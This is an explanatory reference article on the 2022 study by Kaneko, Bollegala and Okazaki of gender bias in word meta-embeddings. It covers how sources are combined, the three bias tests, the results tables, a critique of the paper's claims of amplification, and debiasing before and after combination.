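# Gender Bias in Word Meta-Embeddings: The 2022 Study by Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki

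## What is a meta-embedding, and why might it carry gender bias?

A word meta-embedding combines several existing sets of word vectors into one. Language-processing programs use word vectors to represent what words mean, and a meta-embedding often does this more accurately than any of the sets it combines. But word vectors also pick up stereotypes from text, such as a link between "nurse" and "she". *Gender Bias in Meta-Embeddings* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) appears to be the first study to measure what happens to those stereotypes when the sets are combined.

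Masahiro Kaneko and Naoaki Okazaki were then at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, and Danushka Bollegala was at the University of Liverpool and Amazon. They posted a preprint in May 2022 and published the final paper that December in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics: EMNLP 2022*, which accompanies a large annual conference on language processing. They concluded that combining source vectors makes gender bias worse, and that the bias grows with the number of sources. They also concluded that bias should be removed from both the source vectors and the combined vectors, which gave the best results on two of their three bias tests. They proposed a new way to remove bias by treating one set of vectors separately with several existing methods, then combining the results.

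### Word embeddings and the gender direction

A word embedding is a set of vectors, one per word, that an algorithm learns from a large body of text, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. The 2022 study used source embeddings made with Word2vec, GloVe and fastText. All three algorithms produce static embeddings, in which each word has a single vector, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about money as in one about a river. Newer language models compute a new vector for each context, but in 2022 static embeddings were still common on devices without graphics processors, and Kaneko and colleagues studied only static embeddings.

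The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposite vectors. Differences between vectors carry meaning too. In a good embedding, "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", so subtraction can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that the same subtraction, in a word2vec embedding of Google News text, pairs "computer programmer" with "homemaker".

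The gender direction is the direction that separates pairs such as "he" and "she". In a made-up two-dimensional example, let "he" be (0.6, 0.8), "she" (−0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" (−0.28, 0.96), all of length one. The cosine of "nurse" with "she" is 0.94, and with "he" only 0.60. Subtracting "she" from "he" leaves (1.2, 0), so the gender direction runs along the first axis, and "nurse" has a component of −0.28 along it, on the side of "she". A word with no gender lean would have a component of zero and the same cosine with both pronouns. "Nurse" is fairly close to both pronouns because nurses are people, so only the difference between the two cosines indicates bias.

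In real embeddings, the difference between the two word vectors varies from one gender pair to another, and words like "man" have other uses, as a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and used the single direction that accounts for most of the variation in their differences (the first principal component). When they ranked occupations along the simpler she–he difference, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end. An occupation's position correlated at 0.51 with how strongly American crowd workers rated it as stereotyped, so the rankings loosely match human stereotypes.

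Simple counting would not have found this bias. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention what they think is unusual, yet "nurse" lies closer to "female" in the embedding. The bias comes from the whole pattern of contexts in which a word appears, so it is hard to spot in the text and filter out beforehand.

### Five ways to combine embeddings

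Yin and Schütze introduced the meta-embedding in *Learning Meta-Embeddings by Using Ensembles of Embedding Sets* (2015). Later work usually dates the paper to 2016, when a version appeared at the ACL conference. They promised two benefits, better performance and a wider vocabulary. Their five sources illustrate the second, since only 35,965 words appear in all five but 2,788,636 appear in at least one.

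According to Bollegala and O'Neill's *A Survey on Word Meta-Embedding Learning* (2022), a combination method has to work whatever algorithm produced the sources and however many dimensions each source has. It also cannot assume access to the original training text, which copyright or licensing may keep private, as with the Google News corpus behind the standard word2vec vectors. Without that text, the method cannot retrain the sources, so everything the meta-embedding holds about a word's meaning must come from the source vectors. If those vectors carry a stereotype, the method has no less biased text to compare them with.

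Another difficulty is that the axes of two embeddings do not correspond. *Think Globally, Embed Locally* (Bollegala, Hayashi and Kawarabayashi, 2017) explains that training usually starts from random vectors, so the tenth coordinate in one embedding has no obvious relation to the tenth in another, even when they come from separate runs of the same algorithm. The five methods in the 2022 study deal with this in different ways. Below, $s_j(w)$ is the vector of word $w$ in source $j$, $N$ is the number of sources, and $m(w)$ is the combined vector.

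Concatenation sidesteps the problem by laying the source vectors end to end:

$$m(w) = s_1(w) \oplus s_2(w) \oplus \dots \oplus s_N(w)$$

Concatenation loses no information from the source vectors, but it produces long ones. The 2022 study used four sources of 300 dimensions each, which give 1,200 numbers per word when concatenated. Weak sources can also outweigh strong ones, so Yin and Schütze multiplied their GloVe and word2vec vectors by eight before joining them to the other three. Bollegala and colleagues found that scores fell by 3 to 10 points without such tuning.

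In *Learning Meta Word Embeddings by Unsupervised Weighted Concatenation of Source Embeddings*, Bollegala (2022) proposed a theory for choosing the weights. Because the axes of different embeddings are not comparable, the theory compares embeddings by the inner products between all pairs of words. If each row of a matrix $E$ represents one word, these inner products are the entries of $EE^\top$. The loss is the distance between this matrix for the actual meta-embedding and for an ideal one. Bollegala derived an upper bound on the loss. One part of the bound shrinks as the sources gain dimensions, and the rest measures how badly each source matches the ideal. Good weights reduce this mismatch and can be estimated without labelled data. Kaneko and colleagues cite this paper for their concatenation method, but the formula they give is unweighted.

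Averaging is simpler still. Coates and Bollegala (2018), in *Frustratingly Easy Meta-Embedding*, proposed taking the arithmetic mean:

$$m(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j^*(w)$$

Here $s_j^*(w)$ is the source vector, padded with zeros at the end if it is shorter than the longest source. The result is never longer than the longest source. All four sources in the 2022 study have 300 dimensions, so none needs padding.

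The globally linear projection comes from Yin and Schütze, who called it 1TON. It treats each source as a partial view of a fuller description that nobody has seen. The method starts from random vectors $m(w)$ and one matrix $A_j$ per source, and adjusts both until $A_j m(w)$ comes as close as possible to $s_j(w)$ for every word and every source. That is, it minimises

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{w}\left\|A_j\,m(w) - s_j(w)\right\|^2$$

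with a penalty on large matrix entries and, optionally, more weight on the better sources. It is "global" because one matrix per source has to serve the whole vocabulary.

That is a strong demand, because sources can disagree about a word's surroundings. For "bank", GloVe gives the neighbours "credit", "financial" and "cash", while another embedding of the same text gives "river", "valley" and "marsh". The locally linear method of Bollegala and colleagues, which appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2018, works from such neighbourhoods in two steps. First it finds weights that rebuild each word from its nearest neighbours in each source, by minimising

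$$\sum_{i}\sum_{v}\Big\|v^{(i)} - \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}_i(v)} w_{vu}\,u^{(i)}\Big\|^2$$

where $v^{(i)}$ is the vector of word $v$ in source $i$ and $\mathcal{N}_i(v)$ is the set of its neighbours there. The weights for each word sum to one, and a given pair of words has the same weight in every source. The second step sets the source vectors aside and keeps only the weights. It looks for new vectors in which the same weights still rebuild every word from its neighbours, with a neighbour that appears in two sources counting twice. An eigenvector calculation gives the answer. At no point does the method compare a vector from one source with a vector from another, so the mismatch of axes does no harm. (The appendix to the 2022 study misprints the first formula, with the word's own vector in place of its neighbours'.)

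The last method is the averaged autoencoder of Bao and Bollegala (2018), in *Learning Word Meta-Embeddings by Autoencoding*. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and then restore it. Here each source has an encoder $E_j$, and the meta-embedding is the sum of the two encodings, scaled to length one:

$$m(w) = \frac{E_1(s_1(w)) + E_2(s_2(w))}{\left\|E_1(s_1(w)) + E_2(s_2(w))\right\|}$$

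Two decoders then reconstruct both source embeddings from $m(w)$, and training reduces their errors. $m(w)$ must therefore hold information from each source. Unlike the two projections, which can only rotate and stretch the space, the encoders can also transform it nonlinearly.

Kaneko and colleagues applied this method to two sources at a time, combining the first two and then combining the result with the next. The order of the sources may therefore affect the outcome. They could have combined all the sources at once, since Bao and Bollegala describe the method as easy to extend to more than two. In the 2022 study's formula for the training loss, each decoder uses only its own source's encoding. As written, the formula would train two separate autoencoders with nothing to bring their encodings together. This is probably an error, because it contradicts the study's description of the method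 in the text.

Bollegala co-wrote the papers behind three of the five methods (averaging, locally linear projection and the autoencoder) and the theory for a fourth. The 2022 study is largely a check on the side effects of his own research.

### Why averaging works at all

Coates and Bollegala argued that averaging two embeddings can work even if their corresponding coordinates are unrelated, because the distances between words are what matter in an embedding, and averaging roughly preserves them.

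Take two words, at distance $E_1$ from each other in the first source and $E_2$ in the second. After concatenation their distance is $\sqrt{E_1^2 + E_2^2}$, by Pythagoras, because the two sources occupy separate coordinates. After averaging it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{E_1^2 + E_2^2 - 2E_1E_2\cos\theta}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the difference vector of the two words in one source and the reversed difference vector in the other. If $\theta$ is a right angle, the last term vanishes and the distance is exactly half of what concatenation gives. Halving every distance changes nothing about which words are close to which.

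In a space of many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and the angles cluster closer to 90 degrees as the number of dimensions grows. Coates and Bollegala assumed that difference vectors from separately trained embeddings are random enough for this to apply, which would make $\theta$ close to a right angle. To check, they drew 200,000 random pairs of words for each pairing of three embeddings (GloVe, a word2vec variant called CBOW, and an older one called HLBL) and measured the angle. The means were 1.561, 1.571 and 1.574 radians, against 1.571 for a right angle, with variances of 0.012 to 0.013.

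The mean angles are nearly ideal, but individual angles vary. By this report's calculation, a variance of 0.012 is a standard deviation of about 6 degrees, roughly twice that of random directions in 300 dimensions. For a typical pair of words, with $E_1$ and $E_2$ equal, a deviation of that size changes the averaged distance by 5 or 6 percent. So averaging is a decent approximation to concatenation, with some error in individual distances.

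Combining embeddings can improve accuracy. On a set of 19,544 analogy questions, CBOW alone scored 67.1 percent and GloVe alone 68.7, while their average scored 73.8 and their concatenation 75.5. But averaging CBOW with the much weaker HLBL lowered the score to 49.4.

### From accuracy to bias

None of the five methods distinguishes a useful regularity from a stereotype. In concatenation, if every source vector has length one, the cosine between two words is the mean of their cosines in the sources. Suppose that "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he" by 0.34 in one source and by 0.10 in another. In the concatenation the gap is 0.22 (again this reference's own arithmetic). On this simple measure, concatenation therefore has the average bias of its sources and cannot be more biased than the worst of them. Averaging gives similar results as long as vectors from different sources are nearly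 perpendicular.

Combining sources might also amplify gender bias, because the sources tend to lean the same way. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupation words along the she–he direction in a word2vec and a GloVe embedding, and the two orderings had a rank correlation of 0.81. The 2022 study includes embeddings of both kinds among its sources. Bollegala and O'Neill write that an ensemble typically cancels the noise in individual models and reinforces useful patterns that repeat across them. A shared stereotype also repeats across models, so an ensemble might reinforce it too. If the quirks of each source cancel out and the gender lean stays, the lean will stand out more clearly, even where the raw gap has not grown. This is only an inference from two separate papers, but it makes amplification plausible enough to test.

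García-Ferrero, Agerri and Rigau (2021), in *Benchmarking Meta-embeddings*, concluded that earlier work had overestimated the value of meta-embeddings in practical tasks. They found no significant gain from combining embeddings that encode very similar knowledge, such as word2vec and GloVe. They got their best results by combining text-based embeddings with embeddings built from dictionaries and knowledge bases. All four source embeddings in the 2022 study come from text.

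Bollegala and O'Neill took up this caution in their April 2022 survey, noting that no meta-embedding method had beaten the plain fastText source on GLUE, a collection of sentence-understanding tests. In the same list of open problems, they wrote that it was "an unaddressed concern" whether a method that improves accuracy by pooling sources would also amplify the sources' social biases. They thought it ethically inappropriate to use biased meta-embeddings in applications. The following month, Bollegala posted the study of gender bias with Kaneko and Okazaki.

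## Does combining embeddings amplify gender bias?

Kaneko and colleagues concluded that combining embeddings amplifies gender bias, but their results support a narrower claim. A meta-embedding usually scores as more biased than the average of its sources, most clearly on one of the three bias tests. In most cases, it does not score as more biased than its most biased source.

The study used four source embeddings. The Word2vec set covers 3 million words from Google News, and the GloVe set covers 2.2 million words from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The other two are fastText sets, one from Common Crawl and one from Wikipedia. Kaneko and colleagues combined these embeddings using the five methods described above, without any debiasing, and ran three tests of bias and three of usefulness on every source embedding and meta-embedding.

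### Three tests of bias

The oldest test is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. Its model is the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer people's associations from their reaction times. WEAT needs two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (maths words and art words, say), and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (male words and female words). Each target word $w$ gets an association score:

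$$s(w) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,b)$$

A positive score means that the word lies closer to the male words. The effect size compares the two target sets:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{sd}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

The numerator is the gap between maths and art words, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words together. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* that $d$ always lies between −2 and 2.

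Kaneko and colleagues report the average absolute effect size of three gender tests, numbered T4 to T6. *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) uses the same numbering, with T5 comparing maths with art and T6 comparing science with art. T4 is labelled "male vs. female" and is presumably the original comparison of how close male and female names are to career and family words.

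The Word Association Test (WAT) compares gender bias in an embedding with gender bias in people's word associations. In *Exploring Human Gender Stereotypes with Word Association Test*, Du, Wu and Lan (2019) built a network of 12,217 words from about 3.7 million responses by some 84,000 people, who saw cue words and wrote down the first words that came to mind. They labeled the words in ten pairs, such as he/she, as masculine or feminine, then spread these labels along the network's links until each word's masculine and feminine amounts settled. A word's bias score is the logarithm of the ratio of its masculine amount to its feminine amount. "Building" leans male because participants associate both buildings and men with "tall".

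Each word's score in an embedding is its average cosine similarity with the masculine words minus its average with the feminine words. The WAT result is the Pearson correlation between these scores and the scores from people's word associations. A correlation of zero means the gender leanings in the embedding have no linear relation to those in people's associations.

The third test, SemBias, is a set of 440 analogy questions from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). Each question has four word pairs, and the task is to find the one that best matches "he" and "she". One pair differs in gender by definition (waiter–waitress), one is a stereotype (doctor–nurse), and two are unrelated to gender (dog–cat, cup–lid). The embedding selects the pair whose difference vector has the highest cosine similarity with "he" minus "she". Zhao and colleagues created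 the questions by crossing 22 definitional pairs with 20 stereotyped ones, and they reported the two kinds of wrong answer, stereotyped and unrelated, separately.

Kaneko and colleagues add the two kinds of wrong answer together, so their SemBias score is the percentage of questions on which any wrong pair wins, which mixes stereotyping with inaccuracy. An embedding of random vectors would score about 75, since three of the four pairs are wrong. Zhao and colleagues' results show how misleading the sum can be. On a subset of 40 questions, GloVe's error rate was 42.5 percent. A standard debiasing method raised it to 75 percent, mostly because unrelated pairs won far more often.

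The 2022 paper states that it reports results on this 40-question subset, but its scores are consistent with the full set. Every score on 40 questions would be a multiple of 2.5, yet the paper prints a score of 17.0. Kaneko and Bollegala's full-set results for the same Word2vec and GloVe vectors also add up to 17.0 each.

### Three tests of usefulness

Kaneko and colleagues also checked how well each embedding represents meaning, because an embedding can avoid bias by containing no information. For example, an embedding that gave every word the same vector would contain no stereotypes.

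Two of the checks, SimLex and MEN, use word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The score is the rank correlation between those ratings and the pairs' cosine similarities in the embedding. The third check is part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. Kaneko and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this on the CoNLL-2003 dataset, with the embedding as its input. Higher scores are better on all three checks.

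### The results

These are the scores that Kaneko and colleagues printed for the four sources and for the meta-embeddings made from all four.

| Embedding | WEAT | WAT | SemBias | SimLex | MEN | Tagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 1.31 | 0.47 | 17.0 | 44.2 | 78.2 | 87.8 |
| GloVe | 1.17 | 0.58 | 17.0 | 40.8 | 80.5 | 90.9 |
| fastText (Common Crawl) | 1.31 | 0.53 | 13.2 | 47.1 | 81.5 | 88.7 |
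| fastText (Wikipedia) | 1.08 | 0.50 | 15.2 | 44.1 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| **Average of the sources** | 1.22 | 0.52 | 15.6 | 44.1 | 80.1 | 88.8 |
| Averaging | 1.46 | 0.53 | 18.0 | 41.7 | 80.5 | 89.7 |
| Concatenation | 1.33 | 0.58 | 16.6 | 42.7 | 81.3 | 91.2 |
| Locally linear | 1.39 | 0.56 | 30.0 | 44.2 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| Globally linear | 1.31 | 0.52 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 82.1 | 87.7 |
| Autoencoder | 1.28 | 0.53 | 11.1 | 43.7 | 81.1 | 89.1 |

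All five meta-embeddings score higher on WEAT than the average source embedding. On WAT, four score higher and the globally linear one matches the average. On SemBias, four score higher and the autoencoder scores clearly lower.

The gains in usefulness are uneven. All five methods beat the sources' average score on MEN, but only the locally linear method does so on SimLex, and only by 0.1. The printed tagging average is also wrong, since the four source scores average 86.9. All five methods beat that figure, though the globally linear method falls short of the printed one. Concatenation scored best on tagging, which may have been helped by its vectors giving the tagger four times as many numbers per word as a single source.

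To see whether more sources mean more bias, Kaneko and colleagues repeated the experiment with all six pairs and all four trios of sources, and averaged the scores within each group. Each cell below gives the results for two, three and four sources.

| Method | WEAT | WAT | SemBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1.32, 1.38, 1.46 | 0.51, 0.53, 0.53 | 17.3, 17.5, 18.0 |
| Concatenation | 1.26, 1.30, 1.33 | 0.53, 0.57, 0.58 | 16.4, 16.5, 16.6 |
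| Locally linear | 1.25, 1.29, 1.39 | 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 | 21.7, 25.2, 30.0 |
| Globally linear | 1.26, 1.29, 1.31 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 | 16.0, 16.3, 16.8 |
| Autoencoder | 1.24, 1.25, 1.28 | 0.52, 0.52, 0.53 | 12.0, 12.6, 11.1 |

The study's best evidence for amplification is that the bias score tends to rise as more sources are combined. Every source appears equally often among the pairs and among the trios, so the trend cannot come from adding one especially biased source last. The table allows 30 comparisons, from two sources to three and from three to four. By this reference's count, the score rises in 26, stays level in three and falls in one. Many of the changes are tiny, and the comparisons are not independent, but such a consistent direction is unlikely to be due to chance.

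### More biased than what?

"Amplifies" suggests that a meta-embedding is more biased than the embeddings it combines. Kaneko and colleagues compare each meta-embedding with the average score of the four sources. That baseline is sensible for someone who would otherwise pick a source at random, but it is a low bar for amplification, because a meta-embedding could score above the average simply by resembling its more biased sources.

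The result is different when the baseline is the most biased source on each test. A meta-embedding scores above every source in only five of the 15 comparisons (five methods on three tests). Three of those are on WEAT (averaging, concatenation and the locally linear method), and two are on SemBias (averaging and the locally linear method). On WAT, no meta-embedding exceeds GloVe's 0.58, though concatenation equals it. The autoencoder's SemBias score of 11.1 is lower than that of any source.

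One method accounts for most of the apparent rise on SemBias. The five meta-embeddings average 18.5 and the source embeddings 15.6, but without the locally linear method the meta-embeddings also average 15.6. That method's score of 30.0 may not reflect stereotyping. It keeps only the weights that rebuild each word from its neighbours, so differences such as "he" minus "she" may no longer line up across distant parts of the space. Unrelated word pairs would then be chosen more often. The paper does not report stereotypical and unrelated choices separately, so this is a guess.

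Even on WEAT, a meta-embedding can have a higher average score than either of its sources without being more biased than both on any single test. Kaneko and Bollegala give separate results for T4, T5 and T6. Word2vec scored 1.91, 0.85 and 1.18, and GloVe scored 1.86, 0.43 and 1.21. These average to 1.31 and 1.17, as in the 2022 study. A meta-embedding that only matched the higher score on each test would average 1.32, so concatenation's 1.33 could have arisen this way. The T4 scores are also so close to the maximum of 2 that most of the averaging method's rise to 1.46 probably came from the maths and science tests, T5 and T6.

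The paper's text does not always match its tables. It calls GloVe the most biased source on all three tests, but GloVe has the second-lowest WEAT score of the four sources and ties with Word2vec on SemBias. It describes the locally linear method as less biased on WEAT and WAT, but that method has the second-highest score of the five methods on both. It also states that bias grows with more sources, except for the autoencoder on SemBias, but on WAT, averaging and the globally linear method score lower with two sources than the average single source does.

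Kaneko and colleagues report no significance tests, although they describe how to calculate one for WEAT. Schröder and colleagues advise always giving the p-value beside the effect size. This matters because the WEAT word lists are short, with about eight words on each side. When Du and colleagues applied nearly the same lists to their human association scores, an effect of 0.98 for maths against art had a p-value of 0.06. The WEAT increases in the 2022 study are between 0.06 and 0.24. Those p-values test whether an effect differs from zero. Comparing two embeddings on the same words would be more precise, but the printed averages are not enough to work out how much more.

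On SemBias, concatenation and the globally linear method exceed the average source by about five questions out of 440. The WAT results are more reliable because the test covers thousands of words. Concatenation's rise from 0.52 to 0.58 is too large to be explained by the choice of words, but differences of 0.01 could be chance.

Kaneko and colleagues did not repeat their runs either. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, proposed checking such measures by varying the random seed, the scoring rule and the choice of words. Kaneko and colleagues varied only the scoring rule, by using three tests. The lack of repeated runs may not matter much, because a review, *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), cites high consistency across seeds for gender bias in static embeddings, and averaging and concatenation involve no randomness once the sources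 are fixed. The autoencoder and the globally linear method do start from random values, so small differences in their results call for more caution.

Kaneko and colleagues also used WEAT T4 as development data, even though it supplies a third of their WEAT score. Development data is for making choices before the final test, but they do not explain what they chose with it.

### Less noise could raise the scores

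The paper offers no general explanation for the rise, but it suggests why the autoencoder fares well. Kaneko and Bollegala had earlier used autoencoders to remove bias and found that they spread word vectors more evenly in all directions.

One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is the noise-cancelling that Bollegala and O'Neill describe. If combining sources removes noise from the association scores, the standard deviation in the WEAT formula shrinks, so the effect size grows even if the gap between the mean scores stays the same.

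Suppose the two target sets are equally large, with a gap of $\Delta$ between their mean scores and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within each set. The standard deviation of all the scores together is then $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \Delta^2/4}$, so

$$d = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \Delta^2/4}}$$

The example and the figures that follow are this reference's own. With a gap of 0.10 and a within-group deviation of 0.06, $d$ is 1.28. If combining halves the within-group variance, $d$ rises to 1.52. The maths words are then more alike in how close they are to the male words, but on average they are no closer than before.

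Lower within-group variance could account for the study's largest WEAT rise, in which $d$ went from 1.22 to 1.46. If the average of the three tests is treated as a single test, a fall of about 48 percent in that variance would produce the rise. Combining four equally noisy sources would cut the variance by 75 percent if all of it were noise and independent between sources. The real cut should be smaller, because words in the same set also differ in ways that all the sources share, and because two of the sources come from Common Crawl.

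Schröder and colleagues found that the effect size does not always match the visible bias. They measured the gender lean of job titles in DistilBERT, a small language model. Stereotypically male and female jobs separated more cleanly with a shorter list of titles than with a longer one, but the effect size was lower. They concluded that WEAT is good for confirming that a bias exists but not for measuring how large it is, though they accept that big differences in effect size are probably meaningful. In a 2021 preprint, *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues had already argued that WEAT is not sufficient for comparing embeddings.

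Noise affects WAT similarly, because random scatter weakens any correlation. Neither WEAT nor WAT measures the overall size of the gender lean. If every word's score doubled, the WEAT gap and standard deviation would both double, leaving their ratio unchanged, and the correlation in WAT would also stay the same. A rise in either score therefore means that the stereotype stands out more clearly from the scatter, not necessarily that the words have moved further apart. That could still matter, since a program trained on the vectors could pick up a clearer pattern more easily.

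Noise cancellation does not explain all the results. When vectors from different sources are nearly perpendicular, averaging should behave much like concatenation, so cancelling noise should help both about equally. But averaging scores higher than concatenation on WEAT (1.46 against 1.33) and lower on WAT (0.53 against 0.58). Something else must affect at least one of the methods, perhaps overlap between sources that are not quite perpendicular. Publishing the WEAT gap and the standard deviation separately for each source and meta-embedding would show how much of the rise comes from less noise and how much from a wider gap.

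## Should debiasing be applied before combining, after it, or both?

Kaneko and colleagues recommend debiasing both the source embeddings and the meta-embedding. Doing both gave the lowest bias scores in most of their comparisons, but the advantage was large and consistent only on WAT. They did not check whether debiasing a single embedding twice would do as well.

### Three debiasing methods

Hard debiasing (HARD) comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues and starts from the gender direction that they computed from ten pairs such as she–he. For each word that should be neutral, HARD subtracts the part of the vector that lies along this direction, then rescales the result to length one:

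$$d(w) = \frac{w - w_B}{\|w - w_B\|}$$

Here $w_B$ is the part of the word's vector along the gender direction (or within a gender subspace, if several directions are used). In the earlier two-dimensional example, "nurse" was (−0.28, 0.96) and the gender direction was the first axis. Subtracting $w_B$ leaves (0, 0.96), and rescaling to unit length gives (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0.80 with both "he" and "she".

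Words like "father" keep their gender component because gender is part of their meaning. A final step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along the gender direction, which makes every neutral word equally close to both. This loses some real distinctions, such as the sense of "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation", which "grandmother" lacks. Kaneko and Bollegala point out that HARD also leaves the bias in a stereotyped word if it misclassifies the word as gendered.

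Iterative null-space projection (INLP) learns its directions from data. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, designed it because they found that gender information is spread over dozens or even hundreds of directions. INLP first trains a linear classifier to tell masculine-leaning words from feminine-leaning ones. If the classifier's weights form a vector $c$, its decision depends on $c \cdot w$, so INLP removes the part of every vector that lies along $c$:

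$$w' = w - \frac{c \cdot w}{c \cdot c}\,c$$

This is the same subtraction as in HARD, but with a learned direction instead of a chosen one. After it, $c \cdot w'$ is zero for every word, so all the vectors lie in the classifier's null space and the classifier can no longer predict gender from them. A new classifier may still be able to predict gender from the remaining directions, so INLP trains one on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats.

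Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of debiasing on a GloVe embedding, training on 7,500 masculine-leaning, 7,500 feminine-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating masculine-leaning from feminine-leaning words fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent, no better than guessing. Removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4 percent, while removing ten hand-picked directions lowered it only to 80.7 percent. But a small neural network, which can detect nonlinear patterns, still reached 85.0 percent after all 35 rounds.

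Dictionary-based debiasing (DICT) needs no list of gendered words. Kaneko and Bollegala assumed that dictionary definitions are mostly free of bias, and trained an encoder $E$ to turn each word's vector $w$ into a debiased vector $E(w)$. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\alpha\,\|w - D_c(E(w))\|^2 + \beta\,\|g(w) - D_d(E(w))\|^2 + \gamma\,\big(E(\phi(w)) \cdot E(w)\big)^2$$

The first loss preserves meaning by requiring a decoder, $D_c$, to recover the original vector. The second requires another decoder, $D_d$, to recover $g(w)$, which is roughly a weighted average of the vectors of the words in the definition. The third discourages whatever the definition does not support by pushing the debiased vector to be perpendicular to the encoded form of $\phi(w)$, the part of $w$ perpendicular to $g(w)$. The first and third losses conflict because a short definition leaves out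 much of a word's legitimate meaning as well as its stereotypes.

Kaneko and Bollegala took their definitions from WordNet, a lexical database, and trained on about 55,000 to 65,000 words per embedding. The encoder works on vectors, so it can also debias words that have no definition. It made embeddings more useful, raising GloVe's SimLex score from 39.5 to 45.1. Its effect on gender bias was less reliable. On GloVe, the WEAT score rose from 0.43 to 0.82 for maths against art and from 1.21 to 1.44 for science against art. Definitions can also be biased. For example, one WordNet definition of "nurse" begins "a woman".

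### Pre, post and both

Kaneko and colleagues tested each debiasing method at three points. *Pre* debiases the sources and then combines them. *Post* combines the original sources and then debiases the meta-embedding. *Both* debiases the sources, combines them, and debiases the result with the same method. If $d$ stands for debiasing and $M$ for combining, then

$$\text{pre} = M(d(s_1), \dots, d(s_N)), \quad \text{post} = d(M(s_1, \dots, s_N)), \quad \text{both} = d(M(d(s_1), \dots, d(s_N)))$$

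With four sources, *pre* requires four runs of the debiasing method, *post* requires one and *both* requires five. Kaneko and colleagues used the original authors' code with its default settings throughout.

### Averaging can undo HARD debiasing

Kaneko and colleagues proved that when source embeddings are debiased with HARD, concatenating them always produces a debiased meta-embedding, but averaging them does not always do so.

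Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the gender directions of two sources, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be a neutral word's vectors after HARD. By construction, $d_1 \cdot b_1 = 0$ and $d_2 \cdot b_2 = 0$. In a concatenation, "he" minus "she" is simply the two source differences laid end to end, so the proof takes $b_1 \oplus b_2$ as the combined gender direction. The inner product then splits into one term per source, and both terms are zero:

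$$(d_1 \oplus d_2) \cdot (b_1 \oplus b_2) = d_1 \cdot b_1 + d_2 \cdot b_2 = 0$$

For averaging, the combined gender direction is the average of $b_1$ and $b_2$. Leaving out the factors of one half, which cannot change whether the result is zero, the inner product has four terms:

$$(d_1 + d_2) \cdot (b_1 + b_2) = d_1 \cdot b_1 + d_2 \cdot b_2 + d_1 \cdot b_2 + d_2 \cdot b_1$$

The first two terms are zero, as before. The last two are cross terms, each pairing a word vector from one source with the gender direction of the other. HARD debiased each source separately, so the cross terms need not be zero.

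In an extreme example constructed for this reference, two sources have gender directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a word's debiased vectors in them are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each vector is perpendicular to its own source's gender direction, and the concatenated vector (0, 1, 1, 0) is perpendicular to the concatenated direction (1, 0, 0, 1). But averaging gives (0.5, 0.5) for both the word and the gender direction, so the averaged word vector points exactly along the averaged gender direction even though both source vectors were neutral.

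The leak disappears if both sources have the same gender direction, because then $d_1 \cdot b_2$ equals $d_1 \cdot b_1$, which is zero, and the other cross term is zero for the same reason. Rotating one source so that the two directions match would therefore prevent the leak. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki do not test this.

Real leaks should be much smaller than in the example, because vectors from different sources are nearly perpendicular. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved that the angles between random directions in $p$ dimensions have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{p}$ radians, or 0.058 in 300 dimensions. Coates and Bollegala measured a spread of about 0.11 in real embeddings. Near a right angle, the size of the cosine nearly equals the angle's deviation from 90° in radians, so these figures are also the typical sizes of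 one cross term.

The cosine between the averaged word vector and the combined gender direction is about half the sum of the two cross terms. If the terms are independent, the cosine's typical size is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2}$, or roughly 0.04 to 0.08. With four sources, as in the study, the same reasoning gives 0.05 to 0.10. These estimates were calculated for this reference and are not from the study.

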